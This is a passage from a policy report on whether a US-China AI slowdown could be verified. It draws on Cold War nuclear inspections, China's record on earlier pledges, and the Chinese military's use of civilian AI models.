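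The three stations near Semipalatinsk provided good evidence of a halt in testing at the known site, but weaker evidence about anywhere else. Archambeau and two colleagues had calculated that checking a ban on all tests above one kiloton would take 40 stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union.

A suspicious seismic event could take years to explain. On 1 August 1986 instruments recorded a disturbance near Novaya Zemlya, the other main Soviet test site, where earthquakes are rare. Smith, in *Geosciences*, notes that recordings from the region could not settle what it was. British defence scientists did not publish proof that it was an earthquake until 1989, more than two years after the halt had ended.

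Cochran himself told the Los Angeles Times that stations outside the Soviet Union were already enough to detect small tests (*Joint Effort Aimed at Showing Verification*, 1986). On that view, the new stations improved detection only a little and mainly proved that Moscow would let Americans bring monitoring equipment close to a secret military site.

That access shrank once the tests resumed. A Soviet officer flew to each station a few days before every test to shut down and seal the instruments. Delays in restarting them kept the stations off about half the time in the first weeks. The Soviets argued that the project was meant to confirm that there were no tests, not to measure tests. A seismometer beside an inactive test site reveals almost nothing of military value, so letting foreigners verify a complete halt was much easier than letting them verify a limit on the size of tests would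 have been. The shutdowns also gave Americans advance notice of Soviet tests for the first time.

### How far official views moved

The Reagan administration told the Soviet seismologists that they could visit the American station sites only if they first watched a nuclear test in Nevada and a demonstration of CORRTEX, Washington's preferred way of measuring a test's size. When they refused, it limited their stay to seven days, and they had to choose the sites from maps, slides and rock samples. Cochran complained that American scientists had more freedom to do research in the Soviet Union than Soviet scientists had in the United States.

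Congress was more receptive, and in August 1986 the House voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) credits the project with persuading key moderates that Soviet attitudes to verification might be changing, although NRDC had an interest in saying so. The House dropped the measure in negotiations with the Senate shortly before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland that October.

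In September 1987 the two governments agreed to negotiate in stages, first on better verification of existing treaties and eventually on ending all tests. Physics Today suggested that the project might have contributed to this "small but notable shift" in the American position. The administration had previously considered a complete ban not worth discussing while the United States relied on nuclear weapons. But the United States did not stop testing until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

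The project also bore on American officials' claim that the Soviets had probably exceeded the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests set by a treaty signed in 1974. The officials estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded abroad. The rock under Kazakhstan weakens these waves less than the rock under Nevada does, so a Soviet test looks larger from abroad than an American test of the same size. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued that failure to allow properly for this difference had led to false claims of cheating.

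The Kazakh stations recorded American tests, which gave the first unclassified measurements of how seismic waves weakened between the two sites. Amramina and Pilipenko report that Soviet and American specialists later concluded that no Semipalatinsk test had broken the limit. They add that seismologists in both countries already knew most of what the project found, and that it mainly made the evidence harder for politicians to ignore.

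### From Stockholm to the missile factories

In September 1986, 35 countries signed the Stockholm Document, which required them to give notice of large military exercises in Europe. Any signatory could demand to inspect a suspicious exercise. The host could not refuse and had to admit inspectors within 36 hours, but no country had to accept more than three inspections a year. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet General Staff, had gone to Stockholm to announce that Moscow would accept inspections. Under the agreement, American officers carried out the first inspection on Soviet soil near Minsk in August 1987.

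Four months later, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. The United States had first proposed eliminating such missiles in 1981. Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that one motive for the proposal was to win support in Congress for new weapons, and that Gorbachev's acceptance came as a surprise.

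The treaty provided for several kinds of inspection:

| Type | Purpose | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check the numbers each side had declared | About 130 Soviet and 30 American sites in July and August 1988 |
| Elimination | Watch the destruction of missiles and launchers | Until mid-1991 |
| Short-notice | Check that sites stayed free of banned missiles | 20 a year for three years, then 15 for five years and 10 for five years |
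| Factory-gate | Check what left one missile plant in each country | Up to 30 resident inspectors for up to 13 years |

For a short-notice inspection, the inspectors had to give only 16 hours' notice of their arrival, and they named the site after they landed. The host country then had nine hours to get them there. Each side could make up to 185 of these inspections over 13 years.

The Soviet plant at Votkinsk made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a stage that resembled one in the banned SS-20. To tell the two apart, inspectors at the factory gate could measure what came out and, if necessary, X-ray it.

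Inspectors had no general right to search undeclared sites. American negotiators had called for inspections almost anywhere, but they backed away in 1987, when it looked as if the Soviets might accept, because American intelligence agencies and weapons companies did not want Soviet inspectors at their sites. The transparency-security trade-off therefore limited inspections in the open state too.

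Because inspectors could not see everything, the Soviets agreed to open the roofs of SS-25 shelters at American request, up to six times a year, so that the Americans could check inside by satellite. A ban on flight tests also made hidden missiles less useful, because an army can't rely for long on missiles it never tests.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union took up their dispute over how to measure nuclear tests. The American method, CORRTEX, timed a bomb's shock wave as it crushed a cable lowered into a hole a few yards away. The Soviets preferred seismic instruments many miles away and had objected that the cable would let Americans spy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. They dropped the objection and agreed to try both methods together. Each country exploded one bomb with the other's scientists present,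 in Nevada on 17 August and at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The results helped negotiators agree on checks for the 1974 treaty, which took effect in 1990, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*.

### What had changed in Moscow

The Soviet Union had strong economic reasons to end the arms race. Growth had been slowing since the 1970s, Western estimates put military spending at 15% or more of national output, and the price of oil, its main export, collapsed in 1986. But Gorbachev's predecessors also faced a weak economy and refused nearly all inspections. Economic strain helps explain why a deal was attractive, but not why Moscow accepted inspectors in 1986 rather than in 1982.

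Glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of greater openness, came too late to be the main reason the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors. Competitive elections began in 1989 and a law abolished press censorship in 1990, both well after the inspectors had been accepted. In the mid-1980s, Amramina and Pilipenko report, Soviet censors cut articles about alleged Soviet test violations out of Western journals, even ones that defended the Soviet Union. A state can therefore open particular military sites to foreigners before it lets its own citizens read about them.

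The change of leader fits the timing best. In August 1986, American analysts who followed Soviet broadcasts noticed that Gorbachev was working unusually hard to reassure his own public about the test halt. Their report, in the Reagan Library's *USSR* file, quotes a Soviet general who warned that a country that stops testing falls significantly behind one that continues, and a commentator who was "not very sure that our military comrades are happy about it". Gorbachev went ahead with the halt despite these concerns.

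The economy probably influenced Gorbachev's motives. A leader who wanted to move resources out of the military had more to gain from a treaty and less reason to defend every secret. He may also have hoped to stop Reagan's missile defence programme, which depended partly on nuclear tests. But he opened up selectively, and the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons programme hidden, so access to one kind of site was poor evidence about the others.

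### Inspections that ended

The INF inspections stopped on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in 2019 it left the treaty. Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on arms control agreements, while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. He suggests that closed states may find cheating less risky.

New START, a 2010 treaty that limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads, allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The two sides carried out 328 before the pandemic interrupted them in March 2020. In August 2022, six months after it invaded Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume. The following February it suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to stay within the limits. American satellites could still count Russian missile silos, but without inspectors nobody outside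 Russia could look under a missile's nose cone and count the warheads. The treaty expired in February 2026.

Inspections need the host's consent, so a government can end them just when a rival is most worried about what it is doing. A country that halted its own AI work because inspections let it check a rival's halt would need to know how much it could still detect if they stopped.

### How much of this could happen with AI

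Some of the conditions that helped in the 1980s could exist again. Scientists could start a small monitoring project before their governments had agreed on a treaty, as NRDC and the Soviet Academy did. A centralised government could approve one as fast as Moscow did. If the two sides disagreed about whether a method of checking computer use worked or exposed too much, they could try it together at one site in each country, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear tests in 1988.

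Physical evidence of an AI halt would be much weaker than the evidence for nuclear arms control. Seismometers can detect an underground nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, but they can't detect a training run that way. Once a test site went quiet, there was little left there to hide from them, whereas data centres would stay in use after an AI halt. The halt would also leave the chips intact, while INF inspectors mostly dealt with weapons that both sides were about to destroy.

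L, the loss from trusting a false promise, would also be higher for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. At their peaks, the American and Soviet stockpiles held about 31,000 and 40,000 warheads, so a few secret tests or hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance, which kept L fairly low. A hidden AI project might be only months behind the leader.

Chinese leaders also lack Gorbachev's main economic motive. He wanted to relieve the Soviet economy of the burden of military spending, but they expect AI to help their economy grow. A shortage of chips or a serious accident might make a slowdown more attractive to them, just as Chernobyl strengthened the case for ending nuclear tests.

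Even with a willing leader, the Soviet Union received its first INF inspectors more than three years after Gorbachev took power. AI companies now release several generations of models in that time.

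## How rivals judged China's earlier pledges of restraint

A rival judging a Chinese AI halt would probably give more weight to China's record on its own promises than to the Soviet Union's record. Outsiders have argued for years about four of China's promises: a pledge not to steal trade secrets by hacking, a halt to nuclear tests, a statement about islands in the South China Sea, and a promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

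### Hacking for commercial gain

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed at the White House that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The official fact sheet, quoted by Conventus Law (2015), limited the promise to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The pledge therefore still allowed ordinary spying, such as stealing jet engine designs for the Chinese air force, but not stealing the same designs for a Chinese airliner manufacturer.

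To prove a breach, the United States therefore had to show who the hackers worked for, whether Beijing knew, and what the stolen files were for. The agreement did not provide for inspections. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit* describes a twice-yearly dialogue to review how well each side answered the other's requests for help with hacking cases. The dialogue met three times under Obama, and its successor under Trump met once, in 2017.

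Most of the public evidence came from American security companies that investigate break-ins. One of them, FireEye, tracked 72 groups it suspected of working in China or for the Chinese state. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) counts 262 break-ins by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. The monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

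Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers thought Beijing appeared to be keeping its word. But the fall in espionage began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye put it down to Xi's reorganisation of the military, publicity about Chinese hacking, and American pressure, which included criminal charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014. Reports that Washington was preparing sanctions came out only weeks before the summit.

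According to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*, many others believed that the hackers were hiding better, having cut back on the conspicuous activity that used to give them away. FireEye could count only the break-ins it noticed, so a 90% fall could mean that nine in ten had stopped or that the hackers had become much harder to spot.

FireEye found 13 of the groups still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge. One group stole files about navigational software from an American technology firm. FireEye said the files could serve military or commercial purposes, and that it couldn't tell which without seeing how the group used them.

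American officials eventually concluded that China had broken its promise. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said so publicly, but added that the number of attacks had dropped sharply since 2015. The next month the Justice Department charged two men with hacking that had continued into 2018, and linked them to China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security. Beijing called the charges a fabrication.

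All three explanations may be partly right. The reorganisation probably restrained careless army hackers, and the pledge and the threat of sanctions may have discouraged commercial theft for a while. More careful hackers at the ministry seem to have taken over much of the work that continued. A promise to stop AI research "intended" to produce self-improving systems would be just as hard to judge, because a rival would have to prove the purpose of the work.

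### Thirty years without a declared nuclear test

In June 1996 China said that it would carry out one more nuclear test and then stop. It tested on 29 July and declared "a moratorium on nuclear testing effective from 30 July 1996", in a statement reproduced in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/522* (1996). Like the Soviet halt of 1985, the moratorium came when the government had finished the tests it most wanted. Still, China gave up something of value, because it had carried out only 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States.

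That September China also signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. The treaty is not in force because nine of the countries that must ratify it have not done so, including China and the United States. The organisation set up to run it, the CTBTO, already has more than 300 monitoring stations around the world, but it cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect.

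On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of breaking the moratorium. He said China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT. He also said it had hidden the explosions by muffling them in caverns, a technique called decoupling (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this Washington's first direct accusation that China had violated its obligations under the treaty.

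The same day, the head of the CTBTO, Robert Floyd, said that its stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, added that the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, cites his statement as proof that the charge was "completely groundless". The statement does not prove that, because the network would probably miss a test of the kind alleged.

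Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, then cited a magnitude 2.75 signal from a station in Kazakhstan and said there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). In a second statement, Floyd (2026) confirmed that the CTBTO's network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, but said that nobody could confidently determine their cause from that data alone. Floyd's coordinates are well over 100 kilometres from China's test site at Lop Nur, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026).

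Independent experts could not determine whether China had conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur in 2020. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found that the seismic signal looked like an explosion in some respects, but earthquakes can look similar when only one good station has recorded them. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared photographs of the northern tunnel area from March 2020 and from three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. But a test could have taken place elsewhere on the site, or in a tunnel without disturbing the surface.

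According to Liang, decoupling in a salt cavern has reduced the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of up to 70, and in rock it would reduce it by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton test in rock would then look like one of 8 to 15 tons. Records of past explosions at a known test site may let seismologists detect signals that small, but proving what caused them is harder. The United States was still trying to get better at recognising muffled tests in September 2026, when it set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment*.

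The two governments also lack an agreed definition of a nuclear test. Washington counts any experiment that sets off a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, but Rodgers and Bermudez point out that the treaty's negotiators did not define the threshold. They add that China could have crossed it by accident during a safety experiment.

*Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) reports that China denied the charge without explaining what the stations had recorded. *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026) reports that China has held Youlin Chen, an American seismologist, since November 2024 and charged him with espionage. Chen worked on detecting nuclear tests and collaborated openly with Chinese colleagues. A group working with his family says there are suspicions that his arrest is connected to China's nuclear expansion,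 but nobody has shown that it is. Even so, scientists would have reason to worry about joining a project to monitor Chinese AI like the one American seismologists joined to monitor nuclear tests in Kazakhstan.

The United States has its own reasons to make the accusation. DiNanno raised it while defending Trump's October 2025 order to resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and Beijing called it a pretext for resuming tests.

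Neither side disputes that China stopped testing at the scale it used before 1996. The CTBTO's network detected all six North Korean tests, and the United States has not accused China of any test large enough for the network to identify. China has therefore kept the part of its promise that outsiders could check well. The dispute concerns tests that outsiders could easily miss, so finding no evidence of them hardly changes a rival's belief.

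### The islands Xi said he would not militarise

At the same White House visit in 2015, Xi said that "China does not intend to pursue militarization" in the Spratly Islands, in the South China Sea, where several countries have competing claims. The statement surprised many American officials. China had spent about two years dredging sand onto seven reefs there to build artificial islands.

Anyone with access to commercial satellite images could check whether China was keeping Xi's promise. In December 2016 analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, published images of anti-aircraft guns and what were probably anti-missile guns on all seven islands. By May 2018 American officials said China had also placed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on three of them. The Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise that month,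 saying the deployments broke the promise.

China replied that it was entitled to defend its territory and that the buildings were mostly civilian. Its defence ministry compared the guns to a slingshot that someone keeps ready when an armed man is at the door. Beijing also blamed American patrols, and a US destroyer had sailed close to one of the reefs a month after Xi spoke.

American officials may have read more into Xi's words than he said. In the spring of 2015, his foreign ministry had already stated that the islands would also serve China's military defence. "Militarization" could mean any weapon or only offensive ones, and "does not intend" described only Xi's intention at the time. Still, deploying missiles that can sink ships hundreds of kilometres away is hard to reconcile with any ordinary meaning of the promise.

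This case should worry a rival more than the alleged nuclear test does, because China went ahead even though everyone could see what it was doing. It presumably valued the bases more than its reputation and doubted that Washington would do much about them. Its punishment was exclusion from a naval exercise.

### A promise nobody can check in advance

When China first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, it promised that it would "at no time and under no circumstances" be the first to use one. It has repeated the promise ever since, including in the 1996 statement. This pledge is worded more clearly than the other three, though some foreign analysts ask whether China would still feel bound by it if an enemy attacked its missile bases with conventional weapons. Admiral Charles Richard, then in charge of American nuclear forces, told senators in 2020 that he could "drive a truck through" the policy.

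For more than sixty years, China has kept its promise not to be the first to use nuclear weapons, but this is weak evidence that the promise is sincere. No other country has used a nuclear weapon in that time either, including those that have refused to make the promise, so a government that didn't mean it would have behaved the same way so far.

Outsiders can look at China's forces instead. A country that expects only to retaliate can manage with a small arsenal, so long as some of it would survive an attack. China's arsenal was small for decades, but DiNanno says it is now on track to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030, and satellites have photographed three new fields of missile silos. Many American officials see this as a move away from pure retaliation, but a country worried about better American missile defences might also need more warheads to be sure of retaliating.

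### Which record applies to AI

| Pledge | How precise the words were | What outsiders could observe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Precise, but depended on knowledge and intent | Only the break-ins they noticed | Large fall, then American findings of violations |
| Nuclear tests, 1996 | Clear for large tests, undefined for tiny ones | Large tests well, muffled ones poorly | No large test; one disputed small one |
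| Spratly Islands, 2015 | Vague | Nearly everything above ground | Weapons on all seven islands |
| No first use, 1964 | Very precise | Nothing until a war | Kept, but never put to the test |

These four pledges are too few for a rival to base its starting belief on a count of one kept, one disputed and two broken, particularly since disputed promises attract more attention than ones a government quietly keeps.

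A rival should judge an AI halt by the earlier pledge it most resembles. A limit on the size of training runs would be most like the test moratorium, because it has a measurable threshold and cheating would be easier to hide below that threshold or by splitting up the work. A rival might reasonably start out more hopeful about such a limit than about one on AI research, which would have the same problems as the hacking pledge. If Beijing promised only that it did "not intend" to build dangerous AI, the Spratly case would be a good reason to ignore the promise.

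### Beijing's list of broken American promises

Chinese officials have their own list of agreements that the United States has left: the ABM Treaty in 2002, the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, the INF Treaty in 2019, and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, in 2020. DiNanno said that Russian violations justified leaving the last two, and that American missiles with ranges the INF Treaty had banned were now close to deployment. China was never a party to the INF Treaty, but those missiles could reach it from bases in Asia.

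China has a similar complaint about American arms sales to Taiwan. In a joint communiqué of August 1982, the United States said that it "intends gradually to reduce" these sales. Ten years later it sold Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters, and it still sells weapons there. American officials reply that the reduction depended on China's commitment to a peaceful settlement, a condition that Ronald Reagan set out in a secret memorandum at the time. Each government has therefore accused the other of breaking a statement of intent, and each has replied that circumstances changed or that the other side misread the statement.

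China can point out that the United States has not ratified the nuclear test ban treaty either. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira report that the United States was the only country to vote against a UN resolution supporting the treaty in 2025. On hacking, Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 had already convinced many Chinese that American complaints were hypocritical. Washington's distinction between spying for security and stealing for companies looked to them like a rule written to suit the side that had more to gain from spying for security.

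American officials mostly accuse China, as they do Russia, of secretly continuing what it promised to stop or of stretching the words of a promise. The main American exits from agreements, by contrast, were public. The two missile treaties each required six months' notice, so Beijing would usually learn of a reversal from the news. Beijing would therefore have more reason to doubt that an American AI halt would last than to suspect a secret project from the start. But the Iran agreement had no notice period, and neither would an AI halt that rested only on a president's word.

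## Whether a civilian slowdown in China would reach military AI

The 2015 hacking pledge covered theft for companies but not military spying. An order to slow AI development could leave a similar gap, because Beijing would probably address it to the companies that build China's best models. The order's effect on military AI would depend on where the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, gets its AI.

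### How military-civil fusion works

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of moving technology, staff and facilities between its civilian economy and its armed forces. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces it to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods, mainly to help the civilian economy. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007. Xi Jinping, who also wants civilian technology to strengthen the armed forces, made it a pillar of his defence programme.

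In January 2017 the Communist Party created a commission, headed by Xi, to run the policy. The PLA answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs. Civilian AI policy belongs to other bodies, chiefly the science ministry, the state planning agency and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet.

Beijing has used the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public in recent years. McFaul and colleagues don't know why, but they think the policy's goals for the defence sector are the same. A rival that judged the policy by how often the term appeared in official documents would therefore underestimate it.

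AI can reach the PLA through several channels. Procurement is the easiest to see, because the PLA publishes many of its tenders and contract awards. The PLA also works with the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that do weapons research under the industry ministry. Some civilian universities also have ties to arms makers. Tsinghua, one of China's leading centres of AI research, has cooperation agreements with two state missile and space companies.

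State money is another channel. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that Chinese governments set up an average of 238 new venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018. The 2017 national AI plan directed this system towards AI. People also move between the civilian and military sectors. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded the drone maker Sichuan Tengden in 2016. The company received large investments from two regional governments and sold a combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it around Japan and Taiwan.

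Companies also have legal duties to help the state. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and a 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the government requisition civilian resources in an emergency. Neither law requires an AI company to build weapons in peacetime, but a company would find it hard to refuse an intelligence unit that asked for help.

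The PLA and Chinese AI developers may also have informal contact. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), two committees of the US House of Representatives reported in November that people associated with a PLA cyber unit had repeatedly visited the headquarters of Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI developer. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but did not describe what the visitors discussed.

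### What the PLA buys, and from whom

McFaul and colleagues at CSET collected 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found 1,560 winning organisations and studied the 338 that had won at least two contracts.

| Supplier | Organisations | Total value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $243 million | $747,000 |
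| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | $101 million | $170,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43 million | $161,000 |

Companies that report no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but only about a quarter of the money. They won 61% of their bids, against 63% for state-owned companies. The PLA publishes only the three most competitive bids for each contract, so the real rates may be different. Still, state companies seem to face real competition for at least some AI work.

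Most of the largest suppliers were old defence institutions. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a network of state research institutes, won 92 contracts, and the state electronics group CETC won 90. iFlytek Digital was the only company without declared state ownership to win at least 20 contracts, and its owners include executives of the speech recognition company iFlytek.

These figures leave out all classified contracts. Many of the apparently private companies probably have informal ties to the state, and "AI-related" covers everything from language models to logistics systems and virtual reality. The 2,090 contracts with a published price total only $535 million, a tiny part of Chinese military spending. The data are good evidence that civilian firms sell AI to the PLA, but not of how much the PLA depends on those firms.

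Tenders, in which the PLA describes what it wants to buy, contain more detail about particular models. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examines thousands of them and finds them strikingly explicit about sensitive capabilities, probably because the PLA wants to reach commercial suppliers outside the traditional arms industry.

In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period that called for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. The documents are a small sample from a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Cheung and Lau describe the PLA's adoption of DeepSeek as "nascent".

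The PLA has since asked for a wider range of models. A Reuters review, carried in NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. According to IANS, a later project named DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and models from MiniMax, and required all four to run on a military network with no internet connection. The House committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

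The PLA and its suppliers seem to adopt new civilian models quickly. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The next month the state arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek, and in March a military unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training system that could use it. If this pace is typical, the PLA would notice a halt in new civilian models within months.

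### Would a halt at the companies slow the army?

Sceptics of a civilian halt would point out that the Chinese state can move models, chips and staff from a company to the PLA whenever it likes. The US State Department told Reuters that DeepSeek has "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions about military use. The Soviet Union ran much of its biological weapons work through the nominally civilian Biopreparat, so a rival has some reason to fear that a company could publicly halt its AI work while continuing it for the army.

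The opposite view is that military-civil fusion is uneven and the PLA relies on companies for its best models. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's most capable models. They conclude that restricting chip sales would slow the PLA by slowing those laboratories.

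If export controls on Chinese companies slow the PLA, an honest halt by the same companies should slow it too. But export controls reduce the number of chips in China, whereas a halt would leave the companies' chips in place for the PLA to use. The two views are therefore easier to judge one kind of work at a time.

**Frontier training.** The public evidence suggests that the PLA does not train frontier models itself. McFaul and Bresnick describe a PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips in May 2025 to support research using DeepSeek and Qwen models. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, sixteen would take about 20 years to reach the 10²⁵ operations in the House bill, so they were clearly not for training a frontier model.

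A real halt at the companies would therefore stop the supply of better models to the PLA, unless the government started a project to take over their work. Public tenders might not reveal such a project, and a halt would make it easier to set up by freeing thousands of chips and many of the country's best AI engineers. Singer and Sheehan describe how the government devastated the private tutoring industry and took board seats in some technology companies during the crackdown that began in 2020. A government with that much power over companies could also reassign an AI laboratory. So for frontier training, the sceptics' case depends on a hidden project, and a rival would want to know where the chips and engineers had gone.

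A halt on frontier training would hardly affect the PLA's ability to adapt existing models. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so the PLA can download a model, run it on an isolated network and train it further for military use. The developer can't take the model back. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that outsiders should judge Chinese models by what they can do and not only by how far they trail American ones, and concludes that they can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations.

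Chinese military researchers also use American models to train their own. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on distillation. In one paper, researchers from a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive military source code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could summarise code inside military networks.

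Adaptation has limits, though. A distilled model inherits only some of its teacher's abilities. Cheung and Lau report that Chinese military experts found DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles. The experts thought the more compact V3 suited these vehicles better, but it reasoned less well and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. If civilian developers stopped producing better models, the PLA would have to fix such faults itself or live with them for longer.

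The effect on the PLA would also depend on whether American companies stopped. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Chinese developers dispute this, and Moonshot has denied using distillation to build its Kimi K3 model. If the committees are right, the PLA would lose more from a halt in both countries than from one in China alone.

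Much weapons software runs on small, specialised models. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that drones could navigate and choose targets even with their communications cut. Others at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on battlefield hardware in simulated operations at sea. Neither project needed a frontier training run. Further progress would depend mostly on sensor data, testing and cheap hardware, none of which a civilian halt would affect.

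Larger language models may matter more for planning. Xi'an Technological University claims that its DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. Even if it is true, the university used an existing model.

A civilian halt would slow the PLA's access to better general-purpose models, but most of its current AI projects could continue. A rival government worried about losing control of very advanced AI might accept those projects, because it isn't worried about small target-recognition models. A government worried about a war over Taiwan would gain much less from the halt and would need much stronger evidence before matching it.

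### Exemptions to look for in a Chinese order

Existing Chinese rules often leave out the work a rival would worry about most. The 2023 measures on generative AI, for example, apply to services offered to the public and exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public. The Data Security Law of 2021 leaves rules on military data to the Central Military Commission. If a halt order contained similar exemptions, that might be a matter of drafting habit and not proof of bad faith. But the exempted work could still go on, so a rival should check who and what the order covers:

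- State laboratories. An order addressed to "enterprises" would miss the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the universities.
- Military users. A civilian regulator can't give orders to the PLA, so a rival should ask for a matching order from the Central Military Commission.
- National security projects. A general exception could let any company continue under a military contract. Cheung and Lau describe one private supplier, 100 Trust, that is already eligible for classified work. A safer exception would name the official who can approve a project and limit how much compute it may use.
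- Overseas subsidiaries. An order that applied only "within the territory of China" would let a Chinese company train the same model through a foreign branch.
- Rented foreign compute. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) relays a US congressional commission's finding that Chinese companies have used Nvidia chips remotely in third countries, including Malaysia. The US Commerce Department has issued a rule to stop this, but a Chinese order should cover it too, in case the rule fails.

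The last two matter for the PLA as well as for companies. In July 2024 a PLA unit asked for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer cluster and required the supplier to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. The request was ordinary, but it shows that the PLA is willing to use machines it does not own.

A slowdown order with no stated exemptions could still have a secret one. But if a rival discovered a military training run, Beijing could not claim that the order allowed it.

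### The same questions for American companies

Beijing would have good reason to ask whether an American halt covered the Pentagon. Patell and Guest note that in 2025 the US Defense Department made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. They also cite research on Chinese military analysts' reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at Go. The analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Some Chinese officials would therefore see something like military-civil fusion in the United States.

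The US military also depends on commercial laboratories for its most capable models, so a real halt at those companies would slow its supply of better ones. But it could keep adapting the models it already had and continue its work on drones. In 2025 the United States aimed to deploy thousands of autonomous drones by the end of the year.

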